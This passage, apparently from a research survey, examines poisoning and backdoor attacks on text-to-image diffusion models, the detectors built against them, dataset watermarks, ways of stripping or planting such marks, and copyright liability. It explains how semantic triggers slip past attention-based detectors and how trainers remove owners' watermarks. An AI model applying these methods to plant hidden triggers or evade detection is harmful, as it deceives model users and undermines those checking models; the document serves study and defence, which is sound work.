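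Sorting the pictures by subject first would help, because a batch of backpacks would then be full of logos. It might also expose a split painting, since 24 pictures of a red lighthouse would normally show different lighthouses. Neither group tested this, so it is only a suggestion. The number of requests also grows with the dataset, from 150 for 3,000 pictures to 20 million for LAION-400M, in batches of 20.

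### Tracing a copy back to the planted pictures

Guo and colleagues designed CopyrightShield specifically to defend against SilentBadDiffusion. A developer can use it only after training a model and finding a prompt that makes the model copy a work. In the imagined lawsuit, the copyright owner's complaint would include both the prompt and the copy.

The method estimates how much each training picture contributed to the copy. Each picture z pushes the model's weights in some direction during training, and φ(z) is a compressed record of that direction. The contribution of z to the copy x is roughly

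τ(z, x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ φ(z)

where the columns of Φ are the records of all the training pictures. The score is high when z and x push the weights the same way, and the middle term corrects for directions that many pictures share. CopyrightShield also outlines the elements named in the captions and counts only those areas, so the tulips around a planted lighthouse don't dilute its score.

At the cut-off the researchers chose, the method found 54% to 60% of the planted pictures, and 69% to 89% of the pictures it flagged were planted. Its average F1 score was 0.665, compared with about 0.53 for the best general method they tried.

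At the rates for Midjourney works, a check of 3,000 clean and 333 planted pictures would find 189 of the planted ones, miss 144 and wrongly flag 25 clean ones. False alarms become a bigger problem when poison is rare. With 118 planted pictures among 60,000 clean ones, the same rates would give about 67 correct alarms and 500 false ones.

The developer then retrains with an extra loss term that weakens the link between the flagged pictures and their captions. The table shows the copyright infringement rate (CIR) at a poisoning ratio of 10%, with two general backdoor defences, T2IShield and TERD, for comparison.

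| Defence | CIR, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 51.9% |
| T2IShield | 49.7% | 42.0% |
| TERD | 45.2% | 37.4% |
| CopyrightShield, detection only | 51.7% | 40.3% |
| CopyrightShield, new loss only | 59.4% | 44.8% |
| CopyrightShield, complete | 30.5% | 21.7% |

Averaged over all poisoning ratios, the CIR fell by 56.7%, and the first copy appeared after about twice as many training passes. This is the best result in the comparison, but if a model still copies the work in a fifth of its pictures, an owner who needs only one copy would get it quickly.

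Two figures for Midjourney works at a ratio of 5% are hard to reconcile. The first-attack epoch is 100, the value the researchers assign when no copy appears within 100 passes, yet the CIR is 16.9%.

Guo and colleagues tested only SilentBadDiffusion, on early versions of Stable Diffusion, and say that newer attacks remain an open question. The later multi-element attack by Yang and colleagues plants pictures that contain more of the copyrighted work, which might make them easier to trace, but no one has tested this.

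### Detectors that read attention maps

Other detectors examine what happens inside a finished model when it receives a prompt. T2IShield, from 2024, reads the attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the words, and d is the length of the lists being compared. The softmax part gives each word a map of the places it affects. In a prompt for a dog on a beach, the maps for "dog" and "beach" normally differ. A trigger that takes over the whole picture tends to make the maps of all the words look alike. A simple measure of this is

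D = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

where Mᵢ is the map of word i, n the number of words and M̄ the average map. A very small D is suspicious. One version of T2IShield (FTT) checks single prompts for this kind of uniformity, and another (CDA) uses statistics on how the maps vary together.

NaviT2I, a 2025 successor, measures neuron activity in the model during the first steps of generation. It flags a prompt if one word changes that activity far more than a normal word would. UFID, also published in 2025, needs no access to the model's internals. It changes the prompt slightly and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar.

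*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested these detectors on seven attacks, including the paper's own, SemBD. The figures show the share of prompts flagged, and the last row shows false alarms on an unpoisoned model.

| Attack | NaviT2I | UFID | T2IShield (FTT) | T2IShield (CDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion (words) | 99.0% | 85.8% | 96.7% | 68.5% |
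| Personalization (words) | 100% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 27.9% |
| Rickrolling (characters) | 68.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |
| EvilEdit (words) | 22.2% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% |
| BadT2I (words) | 96.0% | 46.5% | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| IBA (sentence structure) | 83.0% | 25.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| SemBD (meaning) | 12.0% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 2.0% |
| No attack | 9.8% | 18.7% | 11.4% | 5.4% |

The detectors' earlier success rates were high only for some pairs of detector and attack, though the paper's introduction describes them as high. No detector caught more than 37% of the prompts that set off EvilEdit. NaviT2I is the best of the four detectors against most word triggers, but not against Rickrolling.

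### Triggers defined by meaning

SemBD's trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and scene, such as a child flying a kite on a beach, rather than a specific word. "On the shore, a little girl let her kite climb" would also activate it, although the two descriptions share hardly any words.

This works because the model turns descriptions with the same meaning into similar numbers. If the numbers for two prompts differ by at most ε, their keys (K in the attention formula) differ by at most ε‖W‖, where W is the matrix that produces the keys. The same kind of bound holds for the values (V), which have their own matrix. The attacker edits both matrices so that several wordings of a description produce the keys and values of a different picture. Other wordings with similar numbers then produce similar keys and values. In tests with 100 new wordings, the attack succeeded every time on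 Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The detectors NaviT2I and UFID flagged barely more prompts on the poisoned model than on an unpoisoned one. NaviT2I looks for one word with an outsized effect, but this backdoor's effect is spread over the whole description. UFID changes the prompt's wording, but the backdoor still activates when the meaning stays the same.

T2IShield failed for a different reason. SemBD's target picture contained several objects, which kept the attention maps varied. When the target was a single object, T2IShield detected 98% to 100% of the triggered prompts. But its overall accuracy was only 80% to 88%. If half the test prompts were clean, that implies it wrongly flagged 22% to 39% of them.

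A tester might set off such a trigger by accident. The attacker trains the model to behave normally when part of the description is missing, but this doesn't always work. On SDXL, prompts that left out only the subject still set off the backdoor in 37.8% of cases. The tester would still have to try a prompt close to the right scene, and the number of possible scenes is enormous. SemBD also requires control of the weights, and the study doesn't show that an attacker could create such a trigger by planting pictures.

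Looking for unusual prompts, as these detectors do, is also the wrong approach to trigger-free logos. If every prompt can produce the logo, no prompt or word stands out. However, these studies report no results against Silent Branding for any detector in the table.

### Scanning adapters

Sharing platforms check an adapter's preview pictures and compare file fingerprints to stop people from re-uploading someone else's work. According to Chen and colleagues, who made PoisonLoRA, Civitai and Liblib don't inspect the weights. The researchers therefore tried PEFTGuard, a classifier that reads an adapter's weights and labels it clean or poisoned. They trained it on 200 clean and 200 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each.

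Its accuracy was 76% to 84% when the poisoned adapters had the same target as those in training, and 62% to 78% when the target was new. One version, which read only the weights that produce Q, labelled every adapter clean.

Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that PEFTGuard's weakness is false alarms, though they conclude that an attacker could probably evade it by choosing a new target. Every version except the one that read only the Q weights caught all the poisoned adapters, including those with new targets. But even the best version wrongly flagged 16 of 50 clean adapters with familiar targets and 22 of 50 with new ones. At the rate people train adapters on Civitai, that would mean hundreds of thousands of false alarms a month.

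The researchers also designed a program to search for hidden triggers. It tries short prompts and keeps those for which the adapter's pictures differ from the base model's but closely resemble one another, because such prompts may have activated hidden behavior. It then changes the best prompts slightly and tries again.

After 200 rounds, which took more than 24 hours on one data-centre GPU, the search had not found the exact trigger in either test. But in the test with a hidden web address, the best prompt produced a picture with a fragment of text that resembled the address, which would give a person good reason to reject the adapter. Poisoning an adapter in this way takes less than 25 minutes, so searching every upload would be impractical for a platform. The results cover only one adapter, poisoned in two ways, so they are little help in estimating how often a clean adapter would look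 suspicious.

Turning up the adapter's strength is an easier test, but it doesn't work for every adapter or attack. It exposed the web address in the line-drawing adapter, but in another adapter the address appeared in at most 14% of pictures made without its trigger. The hidden Nike logo appeared in at most 10% of pictures at every strength tested.

T2IShield could probably be tried on PoisonLoRA. Chen and colleagues rule it out because they believe it works only on models that process pixels directly, but Chen, Jiang and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on compressed images.

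### Cleaning the weights

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the model further on clean pictures, but this does little if the pictures are unrelated to the trigger. Chen, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with the SemBD backdoor on an unrelated public dataset, once by changing all the weights and once with an adapter. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in both cases. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that their poisoned model still produced a hateful meme after training on pictures of a cartoon car. The poison did fade in Duan and colleagues' preference-training experiment, where every clean prompt contained the poisoned word. Clean training probably works best when it covers the trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know.

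Pruning sets a share of the model's weights to zero, in the hope that the backdoor depends on weights that ordinary pictures don't need. With 30% of the weights pruned, the SemBD attack still succeeded 97% of the time. Pruning 50% stopped it completely but doubled the FID from 23.8 to 47.5, which means the repaired model's images were much worse.

Concept removal tries to make a model forget one thing, such as nudity or a brand. Some methods continue training on everything except the unwanted pictures, and others deliberately increase the model's error on those pictures. A third approach edits the same attention matrices that SemBD edits. If c_word stands for the numbers of an unwanted word and c_neutral for those of a harmless one, the edited matrix W′ should satisfy

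W′c_word ≈ Wc_neutral

This kind of edit may not remove a backdoor. The attacker has already linked the hidden trigger's own numbers, c_trigger, to the unwanted picture. An edit aimed at the ordinary word can leave that link in place, because the method is designed to change as little else as possible. A defender who knows the trigger could redirect it the same way, but one who knows only the unwanted content might block the obvious prompt and leave the hidden one working. This follows from how the edit works, but these studies don't test it.

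Even a successful removal may not last, because fine-tuning on harmless photos can undo it, as Alam and colleagues found for some methods.

### Checking the finished pictures

A filter on finished pictures works whether the poison came from data, an adapter or altered code, but it has to be told what to look for. The logo detector of Jang and colleagues first finds anything that resembles a logo, then compares it with reference pictures of the planted one. But it often matched ordinary yellow circles to the yellow Hugging Face logo, so the researchers added versions of each logo in other styles to make the comparison more reliable.

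A developer who doesn't know the logo can't do the second step. They could instead generate a few hundred pictures from unrelated prompts and look for an emblem that keeps appearing. At a logo inclusion rate of 10%, dozens of those pictures would contain it. This should work better for invented logos than for famous ones, which unpoisoned models also draw.

To catch copied works, a service could compare every picture with a library of protected works and block those with a high SSCD score. This check would miss any work that isn't in the library, and the attacker in SilentBadDiffusion can choose an obscure one. Filters for unsafe content also miss what they weren't built to detect. For example, hateful symbols pass filters built for nudity.

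### Has the model learned a particular work?

The method of Man and colleagues, called D-Plus-Minus, starts from a single work and tests whether a model has learned it. It borrows an idea from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting individual records. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

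Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one picture hardly changes what the model produces. Man and colleagues therefore treat a large change as a sign that the model has learned the picture.

Retraining a large model with one picture left out is impractical, so the researchers approximate the comparison. They collect three to six pictures of the same subject as the work, then fine-tune one copy of the model to learn them by lowering the usual loss and another to forget them by raising it. At several points, they measure how similar each copy's pictures are to the original model's. They divide this similarity by the same measure for unrelated prompts, because fine-tuning changes those pictures too. The final score depends on the difference between the two copies.

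The test set has 429 subjects, made up of faces, buildings and paintings. On average, the method ranked a learned subject above an unlearned one 81% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual results ranged from 70% for faces in SDXL to 95% for buildings in FLUX.1.

These results may overstate how well the method works. Most of the learned subjects came from widely used datasets, while the unlearned ones came from recent uploads to social media and similar sites, so the two groups could differ in fame and age as well as in whether the model had trained on them. The score is also scaled by the lowest and highest values in its class, so a single work can't be judged without others for comparison. Although the theory comes from differential privacy, the test gives no mathematical guarantee about any particular work.

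The tester needs the model's weights but not its training data, which would suit an artist who suspects that an openly available model was trained on their work. The researchers don't report a test on a poisoned model. A model that had learned a painting from pieces might well produce the same test result as one trained on the whole painting. The test would then support the owner's claim without revealing that the owner had planted the pieces.

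### Which defence works against which attack?

"Untested" means these studies report no result for the pair. A dash means the defence needs training pictures that the defender doesn't have.

| Defence | Split works | Trigger-free logos | Word triggers | Triggers defined by meaning | PoisonLoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-match filter | Untested | Scores hardly change | Untested | – | – |
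| Copy detection on whole pictures | Planted pictures score below the closest clean one | Untested | Untested | – | – |
| GPT-4o on sets of pictures | Untested | Finds the logo in examples | Untested | – | – |
| CopyrightShield | Finds 54–60% of planted pictures; CIR falls by 57% | Untested | Untested | – | – |
| T2IShield | CIR falls by about a fifth | Untested | Flags 7–97% | Flags 2–26%, or 98–100% with a single-object target | Untested |
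| NaviT2I | Untested | Untested | Flags 22–100% | Flags 12%, or 34% with a single-object target | Untested |
| PEFTGuard | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Usually finds all, with many false alarms |
| Clean fine-tuning | Untested | Untested | Works if it covers the trigger, otherwise poorly | Over 90% of attacks still succeed | Untested |
| Output check for known content | Untested as a filter | 85% of alarms correct; misses unknown | Misses some hateful symbols | Untested | Untested |
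| D-Plus-Minus | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

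## Can marked pictures prove that a generator was trained without permission?

Picture owners can use data poisoning to collect evidence that a model was trained on their work. They alter the pictures slightly before publishing them, so that any model trained on them shows a trait the owners can test for. Researchers call this a dataset watermark. It isn't meant to do harm, and the model should otherwise work about as well as one trained on the originals. An invented logo could serve as the mark, but most owners would prefer one that viewers don't notice.

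*HoneyImage* (Zhu, Han and Yang, 2025) compares marked pictures to honeytokens, such as a fake customer record that a company puts in its database. Any use of the record reveals a break-in. Marked pictures give a less direct signal, because the owner can't watch the training and has to infer from the finished model's behavior whether the pictures were used.

It is harder to test whether a generator was trained on unmarked pictures. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *DIAGNOSIS* that the best method then available for diffusion models was right only 66.1% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, even with full access to the model. A later method by Man and colleagues did better, but it also needs the model's weights, which a company that sells pictures through a website is unlikely to share. To test for a dataset watermark, an owner needs only pictures that the model generates.

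### From radioactive data to wavy lines

The idea goes back at least to "radioactive data", which Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced in 2020 for networks that sort pictures into classes. As Wang, Chen and colleagues summarize it, the owner alters the pictures of each class so that the numbers a network computes from them share a chosen direction. To test a suspect network, the owner checks whether its internal numbers line up with that direction.

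DIAGNOSIS applies the idea to image generators. It warps pictures very slightly, making straight edges a little wavy, and a model trained on them learns to draw wavy edges. The owner can mark every picture and expect wavy edges whatever the prompt, or mark only some and add a rare word to their captions, so that edges turn wavy only when a prompt contains that word. The second version is a backdoor, and the owner keeps the trigger word secret.

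### One test, step by step

Suppose an illustrator has published 800 drawings, all slightly warped, and a company now sells generated pictures in a very similar style. The illustrator has already trained a small detector network to tell the warped drawings from the originals. They enter 50 of their own captions as prompts on the company's website and run the detector on the results. It flags 12, or 24%.

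The illustrator then needs to know whether 24% is too many to be an accident. DIAGNOSIS counts the result as evidence of training if

√(N − 1) · (a − b − 0.05) > t · √(a(1 − a))

where N is the number of generated pictures, a the share of them that the detector flags, and b the share it flags among the illustrator's own unmarked drawings. The number t comes from a standard statistical table and is about 1.68 for 50 pictures. If b is zero, the left side is 7 × 0.19 = 1.33 and the right side is 1.68 × 0.43 = 0.72, so the test is positive. Seven flagged pictures would have been enough, and six would not.

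The margin of 0.05 is useful because the detector also flags some pictures from models that were not trained on marked pictures. In the fine-tuning experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues, it flagged 5.1% of the pictures from those models and 91.2% of the pictures from models that were trained on marked pictures.

### How often would an innocent developer be accused?

If the detector flags each picture from an innocent model with a 5% chance, independently of the others, the number of flagged pictures follows a binomial distribution. The chance q of a false accusation is then the chance of reaching the threshold by luck. An owner who tests m innocent models has a chance of

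1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

of accusing at least one of them. The table gives this chance for three thresholds.

| Flagged pictures needed, out of 50 | 1 innocent model | 20 innocent models | 100 innocent models | 1,000 innocent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.4% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1.2% | 21% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.016% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 15% |

With a threshold of seven, the test is fairly safe for checking one suspect but very unsafe for searching a sharing site. Suppose ten of 1,000 adapters were trained on the marked pictures and the test flags all ten. It would also flag about 12 of the other 990, so more than half of the flags would be false.

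The figures also depend on the assumed 5% false-positive rate. A model that wasn't trained on the marked drawings might have a style with naturally wavy lines. If the detector flagged 10% of its pictures, the chance of it flagging at least seven would be 23%. Testing the detector on the owner's unmarked drawings can't reveal this problem, because those drawings may look nothing like the suspect model's pictures.

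A stricter threshold makes detection only slightly less likely when the mark is strong. An owner who required 25 flagged pictures would still catch a model with a rate of 91%, and an innocent model with a rate of 5% or even 10% would practically never reach that number.

The published tests produced no false accusations. In each of nine fine-tuning settings, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested 20 models trained on marked pictures and 20 innocent models trained without them, and the test classified all of them correctly. But even zero false alarms among 180 innocent models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.7%. The innocent models also differed mainly in their random starting values, so they provide little evidence of how the test would perform on models made by strangers.

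### How many pictures need the mark?

The answer depends mostly on whether the mark has a trigger. The next table shows how often the detector flagged pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 after fine-tuning on the Pokémon dataset.

| Share of training pictures with the mark | Flagged, no trigger | Flagged, trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
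| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

Without a trigger, every clean training picture counteracts the mark, as it does a trigger-free logo. A positive test requires the mark to appear in at least seven of 50 generated pictures. It appears in fewer than seven when 10% of the training pictures are marked, and only just reaches seven at 20%. With a trigger, marking 2% is more than enough.

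DIAGNOSIS also flagged every model when only a quarter to a half of the training pictures came from the owner. That test used bird photos, and the owner's photos showed different species from the rest. Prompts about the owner's species may have produced a stronger mark than prompts about birds in general, much as a logo added only to pictures of backpacks appears mainly when someone asks for a backpack.

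The trigger depends on the trainer keeping the owner's captions. In *Towards Reliable Verification of Unauthorized Data Usage in Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) replaced the captions with machine-written ones, and the share of flagged pictures dropped from 92–100% to 4–15%, depending on the dataset. A trainer who rewrites captions for other reasons could destroy the mark without knowing it was there.

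Wang, Chen and colleagues recommend using the trigger-free version for this case, marking all the pictures and doubling the strength of the warping. Li and colleagues found that this worked well for Pokémon and celebrity faces but much worse for artworks and landscapes. They suspect that a model treats wavy outlines as part of what a Pokémon looks like, but not as part of a landscape.

### A mark the model wants to learn

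Li and colleagues designed their method, SIREN, around an explanation for why older marks failed. A generator trained to draw a particular dog mainly learns the dog's fur, eyes and ears, and doesn't pick up details that don't help it draw the dog. The older marks, which hid a string of bits in each picture, were details of this kind. When the researchers personalized Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures with these marks, the model soon drew the right dog, but the bits they recovered from its pictures were no better than guesses.

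SIREN therefore looks for a mark that helps the model. If x is a picture, c its caption and δ the mark, the usefulness of the mark is

L(x, c) − L(x + δ, c)

where L is the usual noise-prediction loss. A positive value means that the marked picture fits its caption better than the original does, in the model's terms. A mark on a picture of a dog might, for example, contain faint features that the model associates with dogs. One network learns to produce marks with a high value, while another learns to recognize them. A further loss term keeps the colour changes small as people perceive them.

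The owner doesn't know which model a trainer will use, so the researchers designed the marks with a stand-in, a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that they had briefly fine-tuned on the unmarked pictures. The marks also worked on four other generators, three of them with completely different architectures, and with captions from three captioning programs. They worked with adapters, DreamBooth and two other personalization methods, and on Replicate and Scenario, two commercial services that fine-tune a model on a customer's pictures without revealing their methods.

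SIREN needs no trigger and can work when only a small share of the training pictures is marked. When more than 20% were marked, nearly all tests were positive at a very strict threshold. On the Pokémon dataset, 94.2% of tests were positive at a milder threshold when only 1% of the pictures, about eight, were marked. SIREN did less well on celebrity portraits when the marked share was small. Li and colleagues think this is because Stable Diffusion had already been trained on those portraits and had little left to learn from them.

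### What does "one in a billion" mean here?

The very strict threshold corresponds to a nominal false alarm rate of one in a billion. SIREN's detector gives each generated picture a score, which is low if the picture seems to carry the mark. The tester scores 30 pictures from the suspect model and 30 from a comparison model that never saw the mark. For any score s, let F(s) be the share of the suspect's pictures with scores up to s, and G(s) the same share for the comparison model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two:

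D = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)|

With 30 pictures each from the suspect and the comparison model, D has to exceed about 0.35 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.85 for a rate of one in a billion. If 27 of the suspect's pictures score below some value and only one of the comparison model's does, D is 26/30, or 0.87, so the test is positive even at the stricter threshold.

The chance of such a large gap is one in a billion if both models' scores have the same distribution. But the scores of two innocent models could differ because of their base models, training pictures or styles. The formula would also count a gap in the wrong direction, where the suspect's pictures look less marked than the comparison model's, as a positive result. A careful tester would rule that out by looking at the scores.

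The comparison model in the experiments had been fine-tuned on the same pictures without the mark, which removes some of these differences. Li and colleagues also report checking the test's false alarm rate with different innocent models. But confirming a rate of one in a billion would take billions of tests on innocent models, which isn't feasible.

The researchers trained three models for each fine-tuning experiment, generated 1,000 pictures, and calculated detection rates by repeating the test 10,000 times on random samples of 30. A rate of 100% therefore means that almost any 30 pictures from these few models were enough for a positive result, not that the test would catch every model trained on marked pictures.

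### Do ordinary edits remove the mark?

Both marks can still be detected after the training pictures are heavily altered. Wang, Chen and colleagues compressed the pictures to 5% of their original quality and, in separate tests, blurred them, sharpened them, added noise or changed their colours. DIAGNOSIS still classified every model correctly, while the models' pictures became visibly worse. At the strict threshold, SIREN gave a positive result in all tests after strong compression and in 98.7% after added noise.

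*Exploiting Watermark-Based Defense Mechanisms in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Unauthorized Data Usage* (Datta, Dai and colleagues, 2024) tested DIAGNOSIS against six milder edits. DIAGNOSIS detected all the models after cropping or a colour shift, 90% after three other edits, and 70% after increased contrast.

A trainer could also clean the finished pictures instead of the training data. Li and colleagues passed SIREN's pictures through another network that rebuilt them, which lowered the detection rate to 30% at the strict threshold. But the rebuilt pictures were too poor to sell, as people rated them 2.2 out of 10.

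### Can a trainer remove it on purpose?

Like the weakest attacker, the owner can only supply data, so a determined trainer has a large advantage.

Datta and colleagues use another generator to redraw a few of the protected pictures, then fine-tune the marked model on the new versions, which keep the general shapes and colours but lose the fine distortion. DIAGNOSIS detected 57 of 60 models trained on marked pictures before this fine-tuning and none afterwards.

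That success may depend partly on the threshold. After the treatment, the detector still flagged between 17% and 49% of the pictures on average, depending on the dataset and the type of mark. All of these averages would give a positive test under the rule in the worked example. The researchers presumably used a stricter threshold or a detector that also flags more unmarked pictures. Their treatment weakens the mark considerably but probably doesn't erase it.

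Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dataset Copyright Evasion Attack against Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed a different kind of mark almost completely. The watermarks were known backdoors, such as Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, that make the model draw a fixed picture or put a fixed patch in one corner when a prompt contains the owner's trigger. A fifth of the training pictures carried the mark.

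Their method first finds the marked pictures. A model learns these faster than the others, so its internal activity changes more for them early in training. The method then looks for the trigger by leaving out one word of a caption at a time and checking which omission changes the model's activity most. Finally, it edits the attention layers so that the trigger has no effect.

The mark appeared in 92% to 98% of pictures from prompts with the trigger before the treatment and in 1% to 3% afterwards, averaged over four types of mark on each of three datasets. The quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed. T2IShield, a backdoor defence, reduced the rate to 11% to 14%. Any tool that removes backdoors can also remove an owner's watermark.

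Even a rate of 1% to 3% might be enough for an owner to show that a model was trained on the marked pictures, because a model that wasn't would hardly ever produce one particular cartoon cat from an unrelated prompt. At 3%, an owner who generated 100 pictures would have a 95% chance of seeing the cat at least once. But these rates come from a classifier, and some or all of the remaining cases could be classification errors.

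Gao and colleagues also tested their treatment on a mark designed to resist it, with a trigger chosen so that the marked pictures would change the model's activity as little as possible. The treatment reduced the share of pictures containing the mark from 97.8% to 3.4%.

Gao and colleagues didn't test their method on DIAGNOSIS or SIREN. SIREN should be harder for it because there is no trigger word to find, and an owner who marks every picture leaves no unmarked ones for comparison. Li and colleagues tested SIREN against an older filter that also looks for pictures a model learns unusually fast. The filter found only four of 83 marked pictures and wrongly flagged 38 clean ones. This is weak evidence that SIREN's marks would resist removal, because the same filter also did badly against the marks that Gao and colleagues later removed.

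Other researchers have stopped using marks, partly because a mark can't protect a picture already online. *RECOVER* proposes a test for fine-tuned models that needs neither altered pictures nor the original base model. In *StyleSentinel*, Chen, Wang and Lu look for an artist's characteristic style in a model's output. A style is weaker evidence than a secret mark, because a model can also learn it from imitators or another artist who works similarly.

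### What does a positive test prove?

A reliable positive test shows that the marked pictures influenced the model, but not that the model copies them. A generated picture can have wavy edges without resembling any of the illustrator's drawings, so an owner who wants to prove copying still has to compare the generated pictures with the originals.

The test also cannot show whether the company had permission. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats the origin of a picture and the right to use it as separate claims that need separate evidence. The review covers generated pictures rather than tests of models, but the distinction applies here too. A company's model would test positive even if the company had bought a licence from an agency that represents the illustrator.

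The test also does not identify who used the marked pictures. The company may have fine-tuned a base model that already carried the mark, or merged in someone else's marked adapter. It may also have trained on pictures generated by another marked model, since a subtle mark might spread between models as a planted logo can.

### Planted marks and false accusations

An owner can also plant marked pictures in a trainer's dataset and then accuse the trainer of using them without permission. They could buy lapsed web addresses from the dataset's list and put marked pictures there, or upload marked pictures to a shared collection under a free licence and later deny having done so. The trainer's model would then test positive. A third party could do the same with somebody else's marked pictures to get a competitor into trouble. The attacker in SilentBadDiffusion has a similar plan but needs the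 model to reproduce a copyrighted work, while a planted mark only has to show up in a statistical test.

A dishonest accuser might not need to plant any marks. Every generator has small quirks, such as the way it draws edges or blends colours. Someone with access to a competitor's pictures could train a detector to recognize these quirks and then claim that it detects a secret mark. The detector would appear to work very well, and because the mark is supposed to be invisible, nobody could refute the claim by looking at the pictures.

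The accuser could rule this out by depositing the marked pictures, the detector and the threshold with an independent party before publishing anything. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, a trusted platform adds the marks and runs the tests, so it could keep these records. They would show when the mark was made, but a court would still need evidence such as download logs, upload records and licences to establish how the pictures got into the training set.

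The platform could also make the false alarm rate easier to defend. Suppose it prepares 1,000 equally strong marks for the same pictures, chooses one at random and publishes only that version. Later it tests the suspect model for all 1,000. If the model wasn't trained on the pictures, it is no more likely to match the published mark than any of the other 999, whatever the model's style, so the published mark would come out strongest only once in 1,000 cases. That false alarm rate is far higher than one in a billion, but it doesn't depend on finding a suitable comparison model. Preparing that many marks and detectors could require a lot of resources.

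It is uncertain how much weight a court would give any of these tests. Li and colleagues think they could support a demand to delete pictures or legal action, but their experiments only measure how well the test separates models. Jia and colleagues warn that a detector's score can justify a closer look but still be "far too weak for a public accusation". A judge would probably want to know how often the test wrongly flags innocent models that the accuser didn't choose, and how many other models the accuser tested before finding this one.

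## Who is liable when a poisoned generator copies a protected work or a trademark?

No known court ruling deals with a poisoned image generator, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about ordinary generators. Those cases suggest that a developer could owe damages to an artist whose work a stranger had planted, even if the developer didn't know about the planting. An artist who planted their own work would probably lose the case if the developer found out they had done it.

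Lawsuits over image generators concern three separate kinds of copying. The developer copies pictures to train the model. The finished weights may contain a copy of a picture that the model memorized. Someone also makes a new copy each time the model generates that picture. A claimant can win on one of these and lose on the others.

### What an owner has to prove

In the US, a copyright owner has to prove that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. There are rarely witnesses to copying, so courts let the owner prove it indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are more alike than chance would explain. The copy must also be substantially similar to the original in its protected expression. Anyone may paint a harbour with a lighthouse and a black dog, but they may not copy the way a particular painter drew and arranged them. An artist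 who paints the same scene independently doesn't infringe.

Wang and colleagues, whose SilentBadDiffusion attack splits a work into pieces, write that infringement arises from "unauthorized access and reproduction", but only the reproduction has to be unauthorized. Lawfully viewing a painting on a public website still counts as access if the viewer later copies the painting.

Direct infringement doesn't require intent, so a developer can't escape liability by showing that a poisoner deceived it. Innocence mainly affects the damages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a successful owner can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to suspect it was infringing.

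All this is settled law, but no court has decided whether downloading pieces of a painting counts as access to the painting. It probably does, because each picture planted by SilentBadDiffusion contains a real piece of the work, and a near-exact result would be strong evidence in itself. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, a case about text, is a partial precedent. The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that ROSS, a start-up, trained a legal search tool on questions and answers that a third party had built from Thomson Reuters' case summaries. ROSS lost even though it had received the protected material second-hand and in altered form. But it had asked for a licence and been refused, whereas a developer whose training data was poisoned wouldn't know that the pieces belonged together.

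### Copying in training

Developers in the US mostly defend training as fair use, an exception that depends largely on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Midjourney is using this defense against several film studios, and is now also being sued by EVOX, which licenses car photos. According to PetaPixel's *Car Photography Company Sues Midjourney for Allegedly Copying Thousands of Its Photos* (2026), EVOX alleges that Midjourney took tens of thousands of its photos from public datasets. An attacker would also plant pictures in public datasets.

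The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS in September 2026 was the first from a federal appeals court on fair use in AI training. The judges rejected the defence, mainly because ROSS was building a competing product. They also cited harm to a possible market for licensing training data, an argument that picture agencies will surely repeat. But ROSS's tool only returned existing passages from court opinions, and the judges expressly distinguished it from generative AI.

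In 2025, two trial judges found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge pointed out that the authors hadn't alleged that any copies reached users, and wrote that it would be a different case if they had. A lawsuit over a poisoned generator that draws a protected painting on request would be such a case, at least for that painting.

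The best-known British case on images, *Getty Images v Stability AI*, left open whether training is lawful. Getty, a picture agency, sued over the use of its photos to train Stable Diffusion. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped this claim at the end of the trial because Stability's witnesses testified convincingly that all the training had taken place on servers outside the UK. The judge later had the court's order state that she hadn't decided the point.

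### Can the weights be a copy?

Getty also argued that anyone who brought Stable Diffusion into the UK was importing an "infringing copy" of its photos. The High Court judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this in November 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, 2025). She held that the copying during training didn't change this.

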